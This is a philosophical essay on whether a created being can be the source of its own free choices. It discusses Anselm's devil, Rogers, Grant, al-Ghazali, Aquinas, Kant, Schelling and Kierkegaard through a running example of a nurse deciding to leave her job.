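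Barnwell, in *Why Can’t the Devil Get a Second Chance?*, separates the puzzle of how an angel with a good will and good desires could sin from the puzzle of why he can never repent. On Barnwell's reading, the two wills explain how the devil could choose either way, and beyond that Anselm has only the fact that he chose. This seems right as an account of the text. Someone who rejects step 2 should also expect it, since a full explanation of the choice from what God gave the devil would make step 2 true again. A later follower of Anselm therefore could not supply the missing explanation, and the critics' complaint that an unexplained choice is just luck applies to Anselm as much as to any libertarian.

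### Rogers on what is up to the creature

Katherin Rogers has done more than any other recent philosopher to turn these chapters into a theory of free will. *Anselm on Freedom* (Rogers 2008), the first of two books, argues that Anselm leaves "a small space" for creatures to act as causes in their own right. Williams (2009), in a review, describes the book's subject as Anselm's attempt to make room for real freedom in creatures when a perfect God is wholly sovereign. Rogers thinks Augustine, whom she regards as a compatibilist, did not manage this.

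Her key term is *aseity*, from the Latin *a se*, "from oneself". Theologians usually reserve it for God, who alone exists from himself, but Rogers holds that a creature can have a small share in it. God gives the angel its existence and both its motives, and keeps all of them in being, but when the motives conflict, it is up to the angel which one prevails. On this account, the nurse's mother could be right about where her daughter's compassion and liking for a good salary came from. She would be wrong only in thinking that these facts decided her daughter's choice.

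Rogers thinks freedom does not always require options. Anselm defines freedom of choice as the power to keep one's will right for the sake of that rightness, and God has this power without being able to sin. Everything God has comes from himself, whereas a creature gets its motives from someone else, so an open choice between those motives is the only way anything it wills can come from itself.

In the second book, *Freedom and Self Creation* (2015), Rogers develops this into a general theory. She grants that we did not produce ourselves, but holds that we can form our own characters by choosing from ourselves between open options. Many of our later acts then follow from our characters without any open choice, and we are responsible for them if those characters came from open choices. She supports the theory with an imagined case in which God controls a creature's choice while the creature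 meets every condition that compatibilists set for free action. She argues that if the creature is not responsible in that case, it would also not be responsible if natural causes determined its choices.

Tomas Ekenberg, reviewing *Freedom and Self Creation* for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, doubts that all of this is in Anselm. Rogers reads *pervelle*, a verb Anselm invented, as describing how one desire wins out over another. Ekenberg replies that it describes how a good angel perseveres in justice to the end. He also points out that Anselm never doubts that creatures have free will, and uses it to explain how evil could arise in a world made by a good God. Rogers's Anselm answers a different worry, that if God causes everything, God alone is responsible for everything. Ekenberg's point about the verb is convincing, but his second point is less so, because the student in the dialogue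 raises something very close to that worry when he asks why the devil lacked perseverance.

Rogers holds that God gives the angel two wills so that it has more than one option, while Thomas Williams and Sandra Visser hold that he does so to let the angel initiate an action. On their reading, an angel with a single God-given motive never acts on its own, because God supplied the motive and that motive produces the action. Options matter only because a created being needs them to start something itself. Rogers agrees with them about what happens to Anselm's angel, and also values options for the sake of what comes from the creature itself. But Williams and Visser make it clearer that a second option is not enough unless it lets the angel begin an action.

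Ekenberg puts a case to Rogers that builds on the philosopher Alfred Mele's story about a man called Antti. Manipulators cause Antti to try to do two different things, both of which he would normally abhor. Nothing determines which one he ends up doing, and he approves of it afterwards. Mele concludes that picking between alien options does not make Antti autonomous. Ekenberg observes that God likewise gave the angel both of its options and both of its attempts. If God had instead given the angel a will to read Nietzsche and a will to eat gravel, it is hard to believe that the angel would have become the author of itself by devoting itself to eating gravel.

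Rogers can reply that Antti had values of his own before the manipulators overrode them. The angel had no earlier self for its two wills to be alien to, just as the nurse did not exist before she had a nature. But this does not answer the gravel example, since the gravel-eating angel had no earlier self either. A better answer is that an angel that cares about justice can judge whether it ought to pursue a particular pleasure, while an angel with two cravings has nothing to judge either of them by. If that is right, the angel in chapter 14 needs both openness and a motive that lets it assess its other motives. The Stoics tried to supply something similar by appealing to reason.

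### Whether a choice is a thing

W. Matthews Grant, a philosopher of religion, objects to a different part of Rogers's account. Rogers shares Anselm's view that God causes everything that has being. Grant asks whether a creature's choice has being. If it does, and the creature makes it without God's causing it, then God does not cause everything that has being. If the choice has no being, God can still cause everything that does, but the creature seems to have contributed nothing, and it is hard to see how anyone could praise or blame it.

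Rogers accepts that the choice lacks being. In her later work she says it is not a thing over and above the agent and its two desires, all of which God causes. She counts this as an advantage because most theories on which agents cause their own choices have to give the agent a special causal power. She claims that hers does not, since no new thing comes into existence when one desire prevails.

Rogers's answer is more reasonable than it first sounds. One team's victory in a tug-of-war is not an additional thing alongside the people and the rope, though it matters to everyone there. But the strength of the teams explains the victory. In Anselm's case God supplies all the strength, so Rogers has to say that the strength of the two desires does not decide which prevails. Even if God has nothing further to make, the creature still needs the ability to settle which desire prevails, and it's not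 clear that this ability is any less mysterious than the powers she wants to do without.

An agent might not notice making a choice this slight. Rogers considers this problem in the last chapter of *Freedom and Self Creation*, because she wants such choices to support responsibility for a whole character. She answers that the agent need not notice the choice as long as it is aware of the options. That works well enough for the devil, who knew that he wanted something and that he ought not to. It is less convincing for a nine-year-old girl who spends an afternoon with her grandmother when she would have liked to go out. She knows about both options, but she has no idea that she is helping to decide what sort of woman she will be.

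Anselm's own text is a bigger problem for Rogers. In chapter 20, the teacher says that the devil's willing and the turning of his will were both something, which he had from God, and that only the absence of justice was nothing. On the most natural reading, God causes whatever being even an evil choice has. Rogers can reply that God sustains the desire that prevails and the act that follows, while the devil settles which desire prevails.

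But then a creature decides which of two things God will cause. Rogers is willing to accept this kind of dependence, and holds that God knows our free choices because we make them. Grant avoids it by denying that God's causing a choice would determine it, so in his view the choice can have being, come from God, and still be free.

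## Burning cotton: whether God and a creature can both cause one act

Anselm's angel escapes the argument from production because what God gave it left its choice open. But a maker could also cause the choice itself, and then it would hardly matter that the angel's nature had left it open. Many Muslim and Christian theologians have thought that God causes everything that exists apart from himself, and a choice seems to be something that exists. They disagreed about how much this leaves for a creature to do, and often used fire as their example.

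### With the fire or by the fire

Cotton burns when it touches fire. The philosophers al-Ghazali set out to refute in *Tahafut al-Falasifa (Incoherence of the Philosophers)* took this to show that the fire burns the cotton and cannot help doing so. Al-Ghazali (c. 1056–1111), a Sunni theologian and jurist, replied that people observe the cotton burning when it touches the fire, but never observe that the fire causes the burning or that nothing else does. He held that God burns the cotton, either directly or through angels.

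Al-Ghazali compares the philosophers to a blind man who has never heard of day and night. If the man recovers his sight during the day, he will think he sees colours because he has opened his eyes. At sunset he will learn that the sun had a part in it. A cause that was always present, unlike the sun, might escape everyone's notice.

Al-Ghazali was defending miracles, such as the story that Abraham came out of a fire unharmed. His opponents objected that if everything depends on God's will, a man who left a book at home could not rule out that it had turned into a horse and fouled his library. He replied that God could do this, but has given people the knowledge that he won't by fixing the regular course of past events in their minds. He then offered a milder answer, that perhaps fire does affect similar pieces of cotton in the same way, and God protected Abraham by giving a new attribute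 to the fire or to his body, much as a covering of asbestos lets a man sit in a furnace.

Al-Ghazali's argument from observation supports less than he concludes. If watching the cotton cannot show that the fire burns it, watching cannot show that the fire does nothing either. His further premise that lifeless things do not act at all strengthens his case about the fire, but it doesn't apply to the nurse. In *Agent-Causation*, Meixner similarly thinks that nobody will find causal power in an event, however closely they look. He concludes that only conscious beings, choosing among alternatives, ever cause anything, so on his view the nurse can be a cause but the fire cannot.

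Al-Ghazali also applied his distinction to fathers, saying that a father is not the agent of his son, or of his son's life, sight or hearing, because these come from God. On this view, Aristotle's comparison between begetting children and begetting actions fails. The nurse's mother is also wrong to think that living with a sick grandmother made her daughter soft-hearted, because God made her so.

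*Occasionalism* is the view that God is the only true cause and that created things are merely the occasions on which he acts. If it is true, the nurse's year of thinking accompanied her decision but did not cause it. An occasionalist reaches the conclusion of the argument from production without step 2, because on this view God produces each act directly rather than through the agent's nature.

### Acts that God creates and people acquire

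Most Islamic theologians of the classical period thought that the world consists of atoms and their qualities, and that God creates these anew at every moment. On this view, when skin reddens in the sun, God has stopped creating paleness in it and begun creating redness. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in Arabic and Islamic Thought*, the Mu'tazilites, a school already active in the eighth century, made an exception for human action and held that people produce their own thoughts, choices and movements.

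Suppose a man deliberately hits someone, who falls into a coma. On the Mu'tazilite view, the man produces his choice and his blow directly, by a power God gave him, and he "generates" the coma by producing its cause. The Mu'tazilites thought God could not justly punish him otherwise. One of them, ʿAbd al-Jabbār (935–1025), saw that the exception would not help if the man's motives were enough to produce the blow, since those motives have earlier causes that may lie outside him. He therefore held that a motive does not produce an act without a choice. This amounts to denying step 2, some decades before Anselm wrote about the devil.

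Al-Ashʿarī (874–936) objected that the Mu'tazilites were limiting God's power. In his account, God creates in the man a temporary power for this one blow, and the man *acquires* the act. Al-Ghazali later defended acquisition (*kasb*) as a middle position. He argued that people who deny that creatures have any power cannot explain how a deliberate movement differs from a tremor, while the Mu'tazilites put some events outside God's control. He concluded that God's power and the man's can both relate to the same act, but that the man's power does not cause it.

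It is hard to see what a power contributes if it causes nothing. Suppose a child in the back of a car turns a toy steering wheel left exactly when the car turns left. He knows where the car is going and wants to go there. His experience differs greatly from a sleeping child's, but he isn't driving. Acquisition similarly separates the blow from the tremor by what goes on in the man as he moves. Someone could hold that blame requires only this, but Aristotle asked for more. He counted an act as voluntary only if what moves the person's limbs is in the person.

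The comparison to a disconnected wheel may be unfair to al-Ashʿarī himself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that some interpreters take his talk of temporary powers for specific actions to mean that he stopped short of full occasionalism. If they are right, the powers he attributed to creatures would have some effect.

### Malebranche's true causes

Nicolas Malebranche (1638–1715), a French priest and philosopher, gave a different argument for occasionalism in *The Search after Truth*, which began to appear in 1674. He defines a true cause as one whose connection with its effect the mind perceives to be necessary. When the nurse wants to sign her letter of resignation, her hand moves. But we can suppose without contradiction that she wants to sign and her hand stays still, as it would if she had just had a stroke. We would contradict ourselves only if we supposed that an omnipotent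 God wills her hand to move and it does not. So Malebranche concludes that God's will is the only true cause.

Malebranche's argument depends almost entirely on his definition of a true cause as one necessarily connected with its effect. Al-Ghazali's asbestos suggests another way to think about causes, on which fire really has the power to burn but something can block it. Such a cause can fail to have its effect and still be what produces it when it succeeds. Malebranche's definition also settles the question about creatures in advance. If the nurse could have stayed in her old job with all the same motives, as libertarians believe, then nothing about her is necessarily connected with her leaving, so by his definition she could not be the true cause of a free choice even in a world without God.

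Malebranche still wanted to blame sinners rather than God for sin. In his view, God constantly moves the will towards good in general, and this impulse carries a person towards whatever particular goods she has in mind. The only thing left for her to do is to *consent*, letting the impulse rest in one of these goods, or to hold back and keep looking. In the *Elucidations*, which he later added to the book, Malebranche argues that consent produces nothing new, since a sinner who settles for a lesser good only stops looking. If the nurse had wrongly stayed on for the salary, God would have caused her desire for the good and her idea of the salary, and she would only have failed to look further.

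This is close to what Rogers says about the choice of Anselm's angel, and it has a similar weakness, because something has to account for whether a person stops or goes on. If God does, he is responsible for the sin after all. If the nurse does, God is not the only one who makes a difference in the world. Malebranche could reply that stopping needs no cause, just as a car out of petrol stops without anyone braking. But that would not explain how the nurse can be to blame for consenting, since the car is not to blame for stopping.

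### God sustains and the creature acts

Durandus of Saint-Pourçain, a French Dominican who died in 1334, went to the other extreme, a position later writers call *mere conservation*. On this view, God keeps the fire and its heat in existence, but the fire alone burns the cotton. Likewise, God kept the nurse and her powers in existence throughout her year of thinking, but she alone produced the decision.

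Durandus supported this with a dilemma. If God and the fire both directly produce the burning, they do so either by separate actions or by the same action. If the actions are separate, one of them is superfluous. If they act by the same action, it must belong to both of them, which he thought impossible for two agents that do not share a single power.

If God only conserves creatures, as Durandus held, then the nurse's decision can't be called God's on the ground that God directly made it. The argument from production is unaffected, because it relies on her nature and circumstances, not on anything God does when she decides. Chrysippus's cylinder could likewise roll because of its shape and a push, even if God only conserved it. For the nurse to be the ultimate source of her decision, both Durandus's account of God's part and ʿAbd al-Jabbār's claim that motives alone do not produce an act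 would have to be true.

Francisco Suárez (1548–1617), a Spanish Jesuit, attacked mere conservation in his *Metaphysical Disputations* (1597). Durandus agreed that the ash depends directly on God for its continued existence, but Suárez thought it made no sense to exempt the moment when it first appears. Likewise, if God directly sustained the nurse's resolve on Tuesday, it would be strange if he had no direct part in it on Monday, when she formed it. Durandus could say that the creature produces a thing and God directly sustains it afterwards. But anyone who thinks that no created thing can exist even for a moment without God's direct support will find that hard to accept.

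Suárez also appealed to the miracle in the Book of Daniel in which three men walk unharmed in a furnace. If fire burns by itself once God sustains it, God had to work against the fire to save them, whereas Suárez thought God needed only to withhold his cooperation from it. Durandus's defenders can reply that God could have saved the men by protecting them from the fire, as asbestos does in al-Ghazali's example. The miracle is therefore a weaker objection than the one about the first moment.

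### Wholly from both

Thomas Aquinas (1225–1274) had already defended the position between these two, *concurrence*, the view that a single effect comes directly from both God and a creature. God is the *primary cause*, on whom everything depends for its being, and the creature is a *secondary cause*, which really produces the effect but depends on God in doing so. Aquinas holds that the whole effect comes from each of them in a different way, rather than part from each, as a written word comes wholly from the pen and wholly from the writer.

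In the *Summa Theologiae* (part I, question 83, article 1), Aquinas considers an objection very similar to the argument from production. The objection starts from Aristotle's claim that what is free is the cause of itself. Anything moved by something else is therefore not free. But God moves the human will, so human beings have no free will.

Aquinas replies, in his answer to the third objection, that a free being does cause its own movement, because a human being moves himself to act by his free will. But it does not have to be its own *first* cause to be free, just as a fire does not have to be a first cause to heat water. Somebody may have lit it. God is the first cause and moves natural and voluntary causes alike, each according to its nature. A will that God moves still acts voluntarily, as a fire he moves still acts naturally, and Aquinas says that God is what makes the will's act voluntary.

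The reply depends on rejecting a standard that other thinkers had accepted. In one of his treatises, the ninth-century philosopher al-Kindī defined a true agent as one that acts without anything acting on it. By that definition only God is a true agent and creatures are agents "metaphorically", though al-Kindī did not doubt that creatures have real effects. Aquinas does not think that depending on something makes an agent any less real. *God, Freedom, and Human Agency* (Talbott, 2009) quotes a modern philosopher, Richard Taylor, who similarly holds that determinism does not by itself require anyone to deny that agents sometimes initiate their own acts.

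Aquinas thus accepts that no creature is the ultimate source of its acts, but denies that freedom requires it to be. He seems right that a creature can cause something without being its ultimate source, as fire does when it heats water. It is less clear that he is right about freedom. The fire could not have refrained from heating the water, which doesn't make its act any less natural, but compatibilists and libertarians disagree about whether a voluntary act can be inevitable and still be free, and the comparison with natural causes does not settle this.

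His successors disagreed about this. Domingo Báñez, a sixteenth-century Dominican, held that God first moves the will to a particular act and that this motion never fails, although the act is free. On this view, God moved the nurse to leave and she freely left. Suárez held that God offers to cooperate with any of several acts and leaves the will to determine which, so God was ready to cooperate with the nurse's leaving or her staying, and she determined which it would be. Suárez gives her a larger role, but her determining it seems to be another real event, and anyone who believes in concurrence has to ask whether God caused that too.

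### A choice with two sources

Grant, who objected to Rogers that a choice seems to have being, argues in *Free Will and God's Universal Causality* (2019) that God directly causes every choice, and everything else apart from himself, for as long as it exists. He also argues that creatures are free in the libertarian sense and ultimately responsible for much of what they do. Grant calls this the *dual sources* account. In *W. Matthews Grant's Dual Sources Account and Ultimate Responsibility* (2023), Wessling and Turner consider it the most sophisticated recent attempt to combine the two claims, though they think it fails.

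Grant begins with two conditions that something must meet to determine an act. It must be *prior* to the act, meaning that it explains the act or the act depends on it, though it need not come earlier in time. It must also be *sufficient*, meaning that it could not exist unless the act occurred. Most people imagine that God first decides that the nurse will leave her job, and that this decision then brings about her leaving. Such a decision would be prior, because it would explain her leaving, and sufficient, because an omnipotent God's decision could not fail. Grant concedes that she would then not be free.

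Grant therefore removes the decision. His "extrinsic model" includes God, God's reason, the nurse's choice, and the dependence of that choice on God, but no inner state of God's having decided. God's choosing that she leave consists of her leaving and its dependence on him, where he has a reason and could have done otherwise. The model suits the traditional doctrine that God is simple, with no parts and no changing inner states. Grant then applies his test. God is prior to her choice but not sufficient for it, because God could have existed without her leaving. The same is true of God's reason. God's *causing* her to leave is sufficient, but Grant says it isn't prior, because her leaving is part of it. So in this model, nothing about God determines what she does.

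In his review *W. Matthews Grant, Free Will and God's Universal Causality*, Almeida suspects a trick in Grant's argument, which he thinks relies on two senses of "prior". If God causes a woman to leave, his causing it does not come earlier in time than her leaving. But Grant has agreed that what counts is explanation, and God's causing her to leave seems to explain why she left.

Grant has a partial answer to this. "Ann broke the window" explains the breaking less well than "Ann threw a stone" does, because the first sentence already includes the breaking. But Grant's account of God's causing removes anything that might correspond to the throw. This protects the nurse's freedom by making it difficult to say what God does apart from what she does.

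Wessling and Turner test the model with a story about twins, Tomax and Xamot, whose minds became linked in the womb. Whenever Tomax forms an intention to dance a jig, he directly and simultaneously causes Xamot to form the same intention. One day this happens while Xamot is at a funeral. As in Grant's model, Xamot's intention has two sources, and Tomax's act of causing it includes the intention itself as a component. Yet hardly anyone who knew about the link would blame Xamot.

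Wessling and Turner also argue that Grant cannot clear Xamot of blame by saying that Xamot has no power over what Tomax causes in him. Grant holds that people have power over an event if they could have acted otherwise and the event would not then have happened. Wessling and Turner say Xamot meets this condition, because if he had stood still, Tomax would not have caused him to dance.

The twins are not quite parallel to God and the nurse, because Tomax has an intention, and Grant denies that God has inner states of that kind. Suppose instead that Tomax has a reason for Xamot to dance but forms no intention, and that Xamot's dancing somehow depends on him. Xamot then looks less like a puppet, but it is also doubtful that Tomax has done anything. Grant cannot accept the same doubt about God, because he believes that God gets every detail he wants in creation.

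Almeida raises a related difficulty. If Grant is right, then necessarily God causes the nurse to leave if and only if she leaves. Grant infers that God could see to it that everyone always freely does what is right. Almeida answers that, by the same reasoning, people can see to it that God causes them to do wrong. The equivalence supports neither claim more than the other, so we can't use it to determine who settles what the nurse does.

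*Freedom, even if God decrees it* (2022) raises a different challenge to Grant. It argues that older theories of grace on which God does act through a decree, including those in Báñez's tradition, are libertarian in the same sense as Grant's. This may help Báñez, but it may equally raise doubts for readers who accepted Grant's model to avoid the apparent problems with decrees. Grant has since defended the model against Wessling and Turner in *Dual Sources, the Consequence Argument, and Ultimate Responsibility* (2024), and he returned to the subject in a lecture, *Divine Causality and Human Freedom* (2025).

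### Whether the creature has anything left to do

Durandus's complaint that one of the two causes must be superfluous persists. In another review of the book, *W. Matthews Grant, Free Will and God’s Universal Causality*, Kittle (2020) argues that if one agent brings about an event, a second agent can also bring it about only by getting the first to do it or by doing it together with the first, in which case neither brings it about alone. Neither description fits, because on Grant's account God and the creature each directly cause the whole event.

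Grant considers one version of the objection, on which causing is like supplying a limited quantity of something, so if God supplies all of it, the creature has nothing to add. He sees little reason to think all causing works that way. Kittle answers that the picture was only an illustration and that the objection works without it. Aquinas's comparison with a tool doesn't help Grant much either, because a writer uses a pen to make a word, whereas on Grant's view God causes the nurse's choice directly.

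A better reply is that choices differ from burning cotton. As al-Ghazali pointed out, God could turn the cotton to ash with no fire nearby, so the fire looks unnecessary. But he could not produce the nurse's decision without her. If he wants her to leave for reasons she has weighed herself, her weighing them is part of what he wants, and nothing could replace it.

This is not enough by itself, since a tremor in her hand could not exist without her hand. The reply also requires that her reasons help to produce the decision, which Aquinas would affirm and al-Ghazali would deny. If Aquinas is right, the nurse is not idle, unlike the child with the toy wheel. But she is then a secondary cause, which will not satisfy someone who wants her to be an ultimate source. Kittle also doubts that two agents could each directly make one and the same decision, and he thinks Grant asserts that this is possible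 without explaining how.

### Whether God causes sin

If God directly causes everything that creatures do, and some of what they do is sinful, it seems to follow that God directly causes sins. Grant answers much as Anselm did about the devil. God causes the act, but the act is a sin because it fails to meet a moral standard, and only the sinner causes that lack. Aquinas had compared this to a limp. The power to walk accounts for all the movement in limping, but the unevenness comes from a crooked leg.

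Kittle calls Grant's treatment a solid defence of this view. Almeida objects that the view faces a dilemma. If the sinful act, including its lack, is something real in addition to the act that God causes, then creatures cause something that God does not, and God's causing is not universal. If it is nothing more than the act that God causes, there are no sins. Grant can reasonably reply that a lack is not a thing, just as a hole in a sock is not an extra piece of sock, and that a sock can still have a hole.

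A different objection is harder to answer. If God causes every positive feature of a cruel act and of the situation in which it takes place, it isn't obvious what remains for the sinner to contribute. A forger who makes every stroke of a false signature can't plead that he caused only the ink marks and not their failure to be genuine, because putting those strokes on that cheque is enough to produce the failure. Aquinas's example of the limp avoids this objection only because the leg was already crooked, and there was no such earlier defect to explain the devil's first sin.

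Even if the defence succeeds, it gives the nurse an odd sort of independence, because she can begin something without God only by doing wrong. If her decision to leave was good, there was no lack in it, and God directly caused everything in it that she caused.

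## Kant's automaton: whether a maker can give independence

Durandus gave God no direct part in the nurse's decision, but he still thought that God created her. Immanuel Kant, in the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), argued that being created by God would by itself make her a puppet, unless there is more to her than her life in time.

### The turnspit

Kant starts from a problem that, unlike the argument from production, does not depend on the nurse having a maker. If her decision is an event in time, it is the necessary result of what came earlier. The past is no longer in her power, so she is never free at the moment she acts. Kant adds that this would be true even if she had always existed and owed nothing to God or anyone else, because she would still only be continuing a series of events that she could no longer change.

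Kant knew the reply, familiar from Chrysippus and Leibniz, that an act is free if its causes lie inside the agent, and he called it a "wretched subterfuge". He compared it to calling a projectile's flight free because nothing pushes it once it is in the air, or to saying that a clock moves its own hands. Inner causes, whether instincts or carefully reasoned thoughts, have earlier causes too. If this were all the freedom we had, he said, it would be no better than that of a turnspit, a wind-up machine for roasting meat.

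The comparison is partly unfair, because a turnspit keeps turning with no meat on it, whereas the nurse would have changed her plans if the nursing school had turned out to be a fraud. Kant could admit this difference, which he would call psychological, but deny that it is enough to justify blame. Frisch (2023), in *Freiheit vom Absoluten*, notes that Kant's reasoning is close to what philosophers now call the consequence argument. On that argument, if determinism is true, our acts are consequences of the laws of nature and the distant past, and since neither of those is up to us, our acts aren't either. Frisch adds that Kant relies on the disputed premise that causes which determine an act in advance make it necessary. The turnspit comparison doesn't settle the dispute, because a compatibilist can answer that the nurse would have stayed if she had wanted to, and that this is all it means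 for staying to be in her power.

Kant's own solution depends on a theory from his earlier *Critique of Pure Reason*. He held that space and time belong to the way human beings experience things. He distinguished *appearances*, which are things as we experience them, from *things in themselves*, which are the same things apart from our experience. As an appearance, the nurse has a past that determines everything she does. Someone who knew all her motives and circumstances could predict her resignation as reliably as an eclipse. But as a thing in itself she is not in time, so nothing earlier determines her will. Her whole life, as it appears, results from a character that she gives herself.

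Kant thinks that people's moral judgements support this. A man can explain a wrong he did by bad habits that he let grow, and still blame himself for it. People even blame those who seem to have been wicked since childhood, which Kant thinks they could not do unless they supposed that the wickedness had a free cause. That is weak evidence, since such blame may be unjust. Kant respected Joseph Priestley, who believed that everything happens by necessity, for admitting that remorse would then be absurd.

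### Vaucanson's automaton

Kant then raises a difficulty about creation. Even if the nurse in herself is outside time, God causes the existence of everything, including her. So what determines her actions seems to lie in God and to be wholly out of her power.

If a created person's acts in time belonged to her as she is in herself, Kant says, she could not be free. She would be a marionette, or an automaton like those of Jacques de Vaucanson, a French inventor who exhibited a mechanical flute player and duck in the 1730s. Self-consciousness would make her a thinking automaton, but she would be deluded if she took her feeling of spontaneity for freedom, because although many of the causes of her movements would be inside her, the last and highest would be "in a foreign hand".

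Kant's way out has four steps:

1. Time belongs only to the way things appear, so things in themselves are not in time.
2. To create something is to bring the thing itself into existence. God therefore creates things in themselves, and it would be a contradiction to say that he creates appearances.
3. The nurse's resignation, as an event with a date and earlier causes, is an appearance. So God does not cause it by creating her, although he causes the existence of the woman who resigns.
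4. If she can be free in spite of natural causes, then having a creator makes no difference to her freedom.

Kant thought that people who believe in creation and also think time is real cannot escape the problem this way. If God made beings that exist in time, he would be the author of the whole mechanism of their actions. Kant thought it would be more consistent to agree with Spinoza that creatures are not separate substances and that their acts are God's acts. He also rejected a compromise by his contemporary Moses Mendelssohn, who held that finite beings must exist in time but God need not. Kant objected that God would then have to create them under a condition, time, that he had not made.

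### What Kant leaves unexplained

The third step achieves less than it seems to. A printer who cuts a woodblock does not cut the prints, but the block determines how they look. If God made the nurse as she is in herself, and her life is how that self appears, he seems to have settled what her life would be like. Kant can avoid this only if God gave her existence without giving her the character from which her life follows. Kant says that she makes this character herself, but taking her out of time does not show that a created being could do so. The second step of the argument from production would still hold if her acts followed timelessly from her nature, because the argument does not refer to time.

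Frisch finds a similar gap in the *Critique of Pure Reason*. Kant says there that we can trace a free act back to a cause outside time, but can't explain why that cause gives rise to just this character in our experience. Frisch quotes the philosopher Sebastian Gardner, who points out that nothing in Kant's system rules out further conditions, also outside time, that determine the cause itself. God's creation of the cause would be an obvious candidate for such a condition.

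Kant's solution also has an odd consequence for the past. He writes that an act, "with all the past which determines it", belongs to the character that a person makes for himself. Taken literally, this means that the nurse is responsible for her grandmother's illness, since it helped to form her. But the grandmother makes her own character too, so the two women would have to produce their shared past together. Kant may have meant something weaker, but it is hard to see what weaker claim would be enough. If the illness shaped the nurse and she had no part in causing it, at least some of her character came from outside her.

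Kant admitted that his solution "involves great difficulty", and asked whether any other was easier. Aylsworth (2018), in *Cracks in the Keystone*, treats such admissions as central to Kant's view. In the *Groundwork*, Kant says that philosophers must remove the apparent contradiction between freedom and natural necessity, although nobody will ever comprehend how freedom is possible. On Aylsworth's reading, we can't know exactly how a person's character outside time relates to the character we observe, or what the self in itself is like as a first cause. We know that we are free only because we know that the moral law binds us. A thief who knows that he ought not to have stolen can conclude that he could have left the thing alone.

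Aylsworth sees an advantage in this, because Kantians no longer have to give an implausible explanation of how freedom works. But the thief's reasoning will convince only someone who is already sure that the moral law binds him in a way that requires this freedom. Someone who suspects he is a thinking automaton could just as well suspect that his sense of obligation is part of the mechanism.

Aylsworth reports that some readers take Kant to claim only that people are justified in thinking of themselves as free when they deliberate about what is right. This reading avoids the strange metaphysics. But a thinking automaton that deliberated would have the same justification, so Kant would not have shown that the nurse is any freer than the automaton.

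### Schelling on the offspring and the eye

Friedrich Schelling, in *F. W. J. Schelling's philosophische Schriften* (1809), a collection that includes his essay on human freedom, credits Kant and his successors with the first complete account of freedom as self-determination. He thinks they have not explained how this freedom fits with everything else, including God. Infinite power seems to leave no room for finite power, he writes, just as the sun puts out every other light in the sky. He rejects the answer that God holds back his power so that people can act, because they would cease to exist if God withdrew it for a moment.

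Schelling denies that dependence rules out independence. Calling a thing dependent means that it can exist only as a consequence of something else. This does not specify what the thing is, so Schelling infers that it leaves open whether the thing acts freely.

Schelling's first example is offspring. He holds that every living individual depends on another to come into existence, but not for what it then is. A man's son is himself a man, and nobody finds this contradictory. The example is limited, because the nurse can outlive her parents, whereas he has just said that she could not exist for a moment without God.

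The eye is a better example in this respect, because it can exist only as part of a living body. Schelling says it nevertheless has a life of its own, and even a kind of freedom, which it shows by being able to fall ill. A turnspit can also jam while everything else in the kitchen works, but Schelling could reply that a jam is a fault only for the cook, whereas disease is bad for the living thing itself. Still, an eye doesn't decide anything when it develops a cataract, so the example shows at most that something can work in its own way even while it constantly depends on a larger whole. Chrysippus had already claimed nearly as much for his cylinder.

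Schelling claims more than this for creatures. He says they can have a *derived absoluteness*, meaning that they stand on their own and act from themselves even though their independence comes from God. He thinks this is the central concept of all philosophy and contains no contradiction. Carvalho (2025), in *O Conflito entre a Necessidade e a Liberdade na Freiheitsschrift*, describes it as Schelling's way of making room for human freedom in a system where everything is in God.

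Schelling also argues that what God makes *must* be independent. If a dependent thing were nothing in its own right, he reasons, there would be dependence without anything that depends. This is a fair point against the view that creatures are mere states of God, but a stone is also something in its own right, and it doesn't originate actions. He adds that God creates to reveal himself, and can do so only in beings like himself, which act freely. He can't see why a perfect being would take pleasure in even the most perfect machine. That may be a good reason for God to want free creatures, but it doesn't show that he can make them.

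Schelling noticed that his account so far did not single out human beings, since he held that will underlies everything that exists. He says human freedom is distinctive because it is a capacity for good and evil. But he cannot see how such a capacity could come from a God who is pure goodness, so he concludes that it must have a root independent of God. He admits that his earlier derivation of freedom from God was probably not quite right. According to Epoché Magazine's *Freedom, God, and Ground* (2024), he finds this root in a dark "ground" that is within God but is not God himself. He therefore denies that a purely good maker could be the whole source of a creature's independence.

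### A character chosen outside time

Schelling also developed Kant's suggestion that people make their own characters outside time. Epoché Magazine illustrates this with Schelling's example of Judas, whose betrayal of Christ came from a sinful character he had chosen by his own will. Carvalho takes this as Schelling's way of reconciling determinism with responsibility. Judas's act follows from his character, but he is to blame for it because his character is his own deed.

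This would fill the gap in Kant's solution. God would give a person existence, and the person would give herself a nature, so step 1 of the argument from production would be false. Leibniz also denied that God makes people's natures, but he did not think people make them either. The nurse's mother could still be right about what happened in the house, but she would be wrong to think it was the ultimate source of her daughter's character.

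Judas would have to choose his character outside time altogether. If he had chosen it before he was born, or before time began, the choice would belong to a past no longer in his power, and he would be a turnspit that had wound itself up. But a choice outside time is hard to recognise as a choice. The nurse spent a year comparing two lives, which she could not have done outside time. She can't remember choosing her whole character, and she could not have had any motives for choosing it, since her motives are part of it. Even Anselm's devil had two desires to choose between. So Schelling explains why her nature would be her own if she chose it, but not how a being without a nature could choose one.

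### Kierkegaard on omnipotence

In a journal entry of 1846, the Danish philosopher Søren Kierkegaard (1813–1855) argued that only God's omnipotence can make something independent of itself. People tend to assume that the more power a maker has, the less independent its creation can be, but Kierkegaard thought this was true only of finite power. A person who has power over someone else is "himself captive in having it", and so can't make the other wholly free. Only omnipotence can "withdraw itself again in a manifestation of omnipotence", and so leave what it makes independent. Frawley quotes and explains the entry in *The Doctrine of Creatio Ex Nihilo in the Thought of Søren Kierkegaard*.

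Suppose the nurse's aunt pays her fees and tells her that she owes nothing in return. The aunt may mean it, but she will probably still want thanks or hope that her niece turns out well, and the nurse will know this. Frawley explains that human wills compete, so one person's power reduces another's freedom. God does not compete in this way, and for Kierkegaard, when God causes something, he does not override what people choose.

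Schelling had said that people would cease to exist if God withdrew his power. Kierkegaard agreed that the world would be nothing without God for a single moment, so the withdrawal he describes must be compatible with God sustaining the world. He probably means that God keeps the nurse in existence without controlling what she decides, which is close to Durandus's view. In one respect her parents gave her more independence than this, because she can go on living after they die. Some people are also quite good at giving others independence of will. A driving instructor, for example, succeeds when her pupil no longer needs her. Kierkegaard can answer that he claimed only that no human being does this completely.

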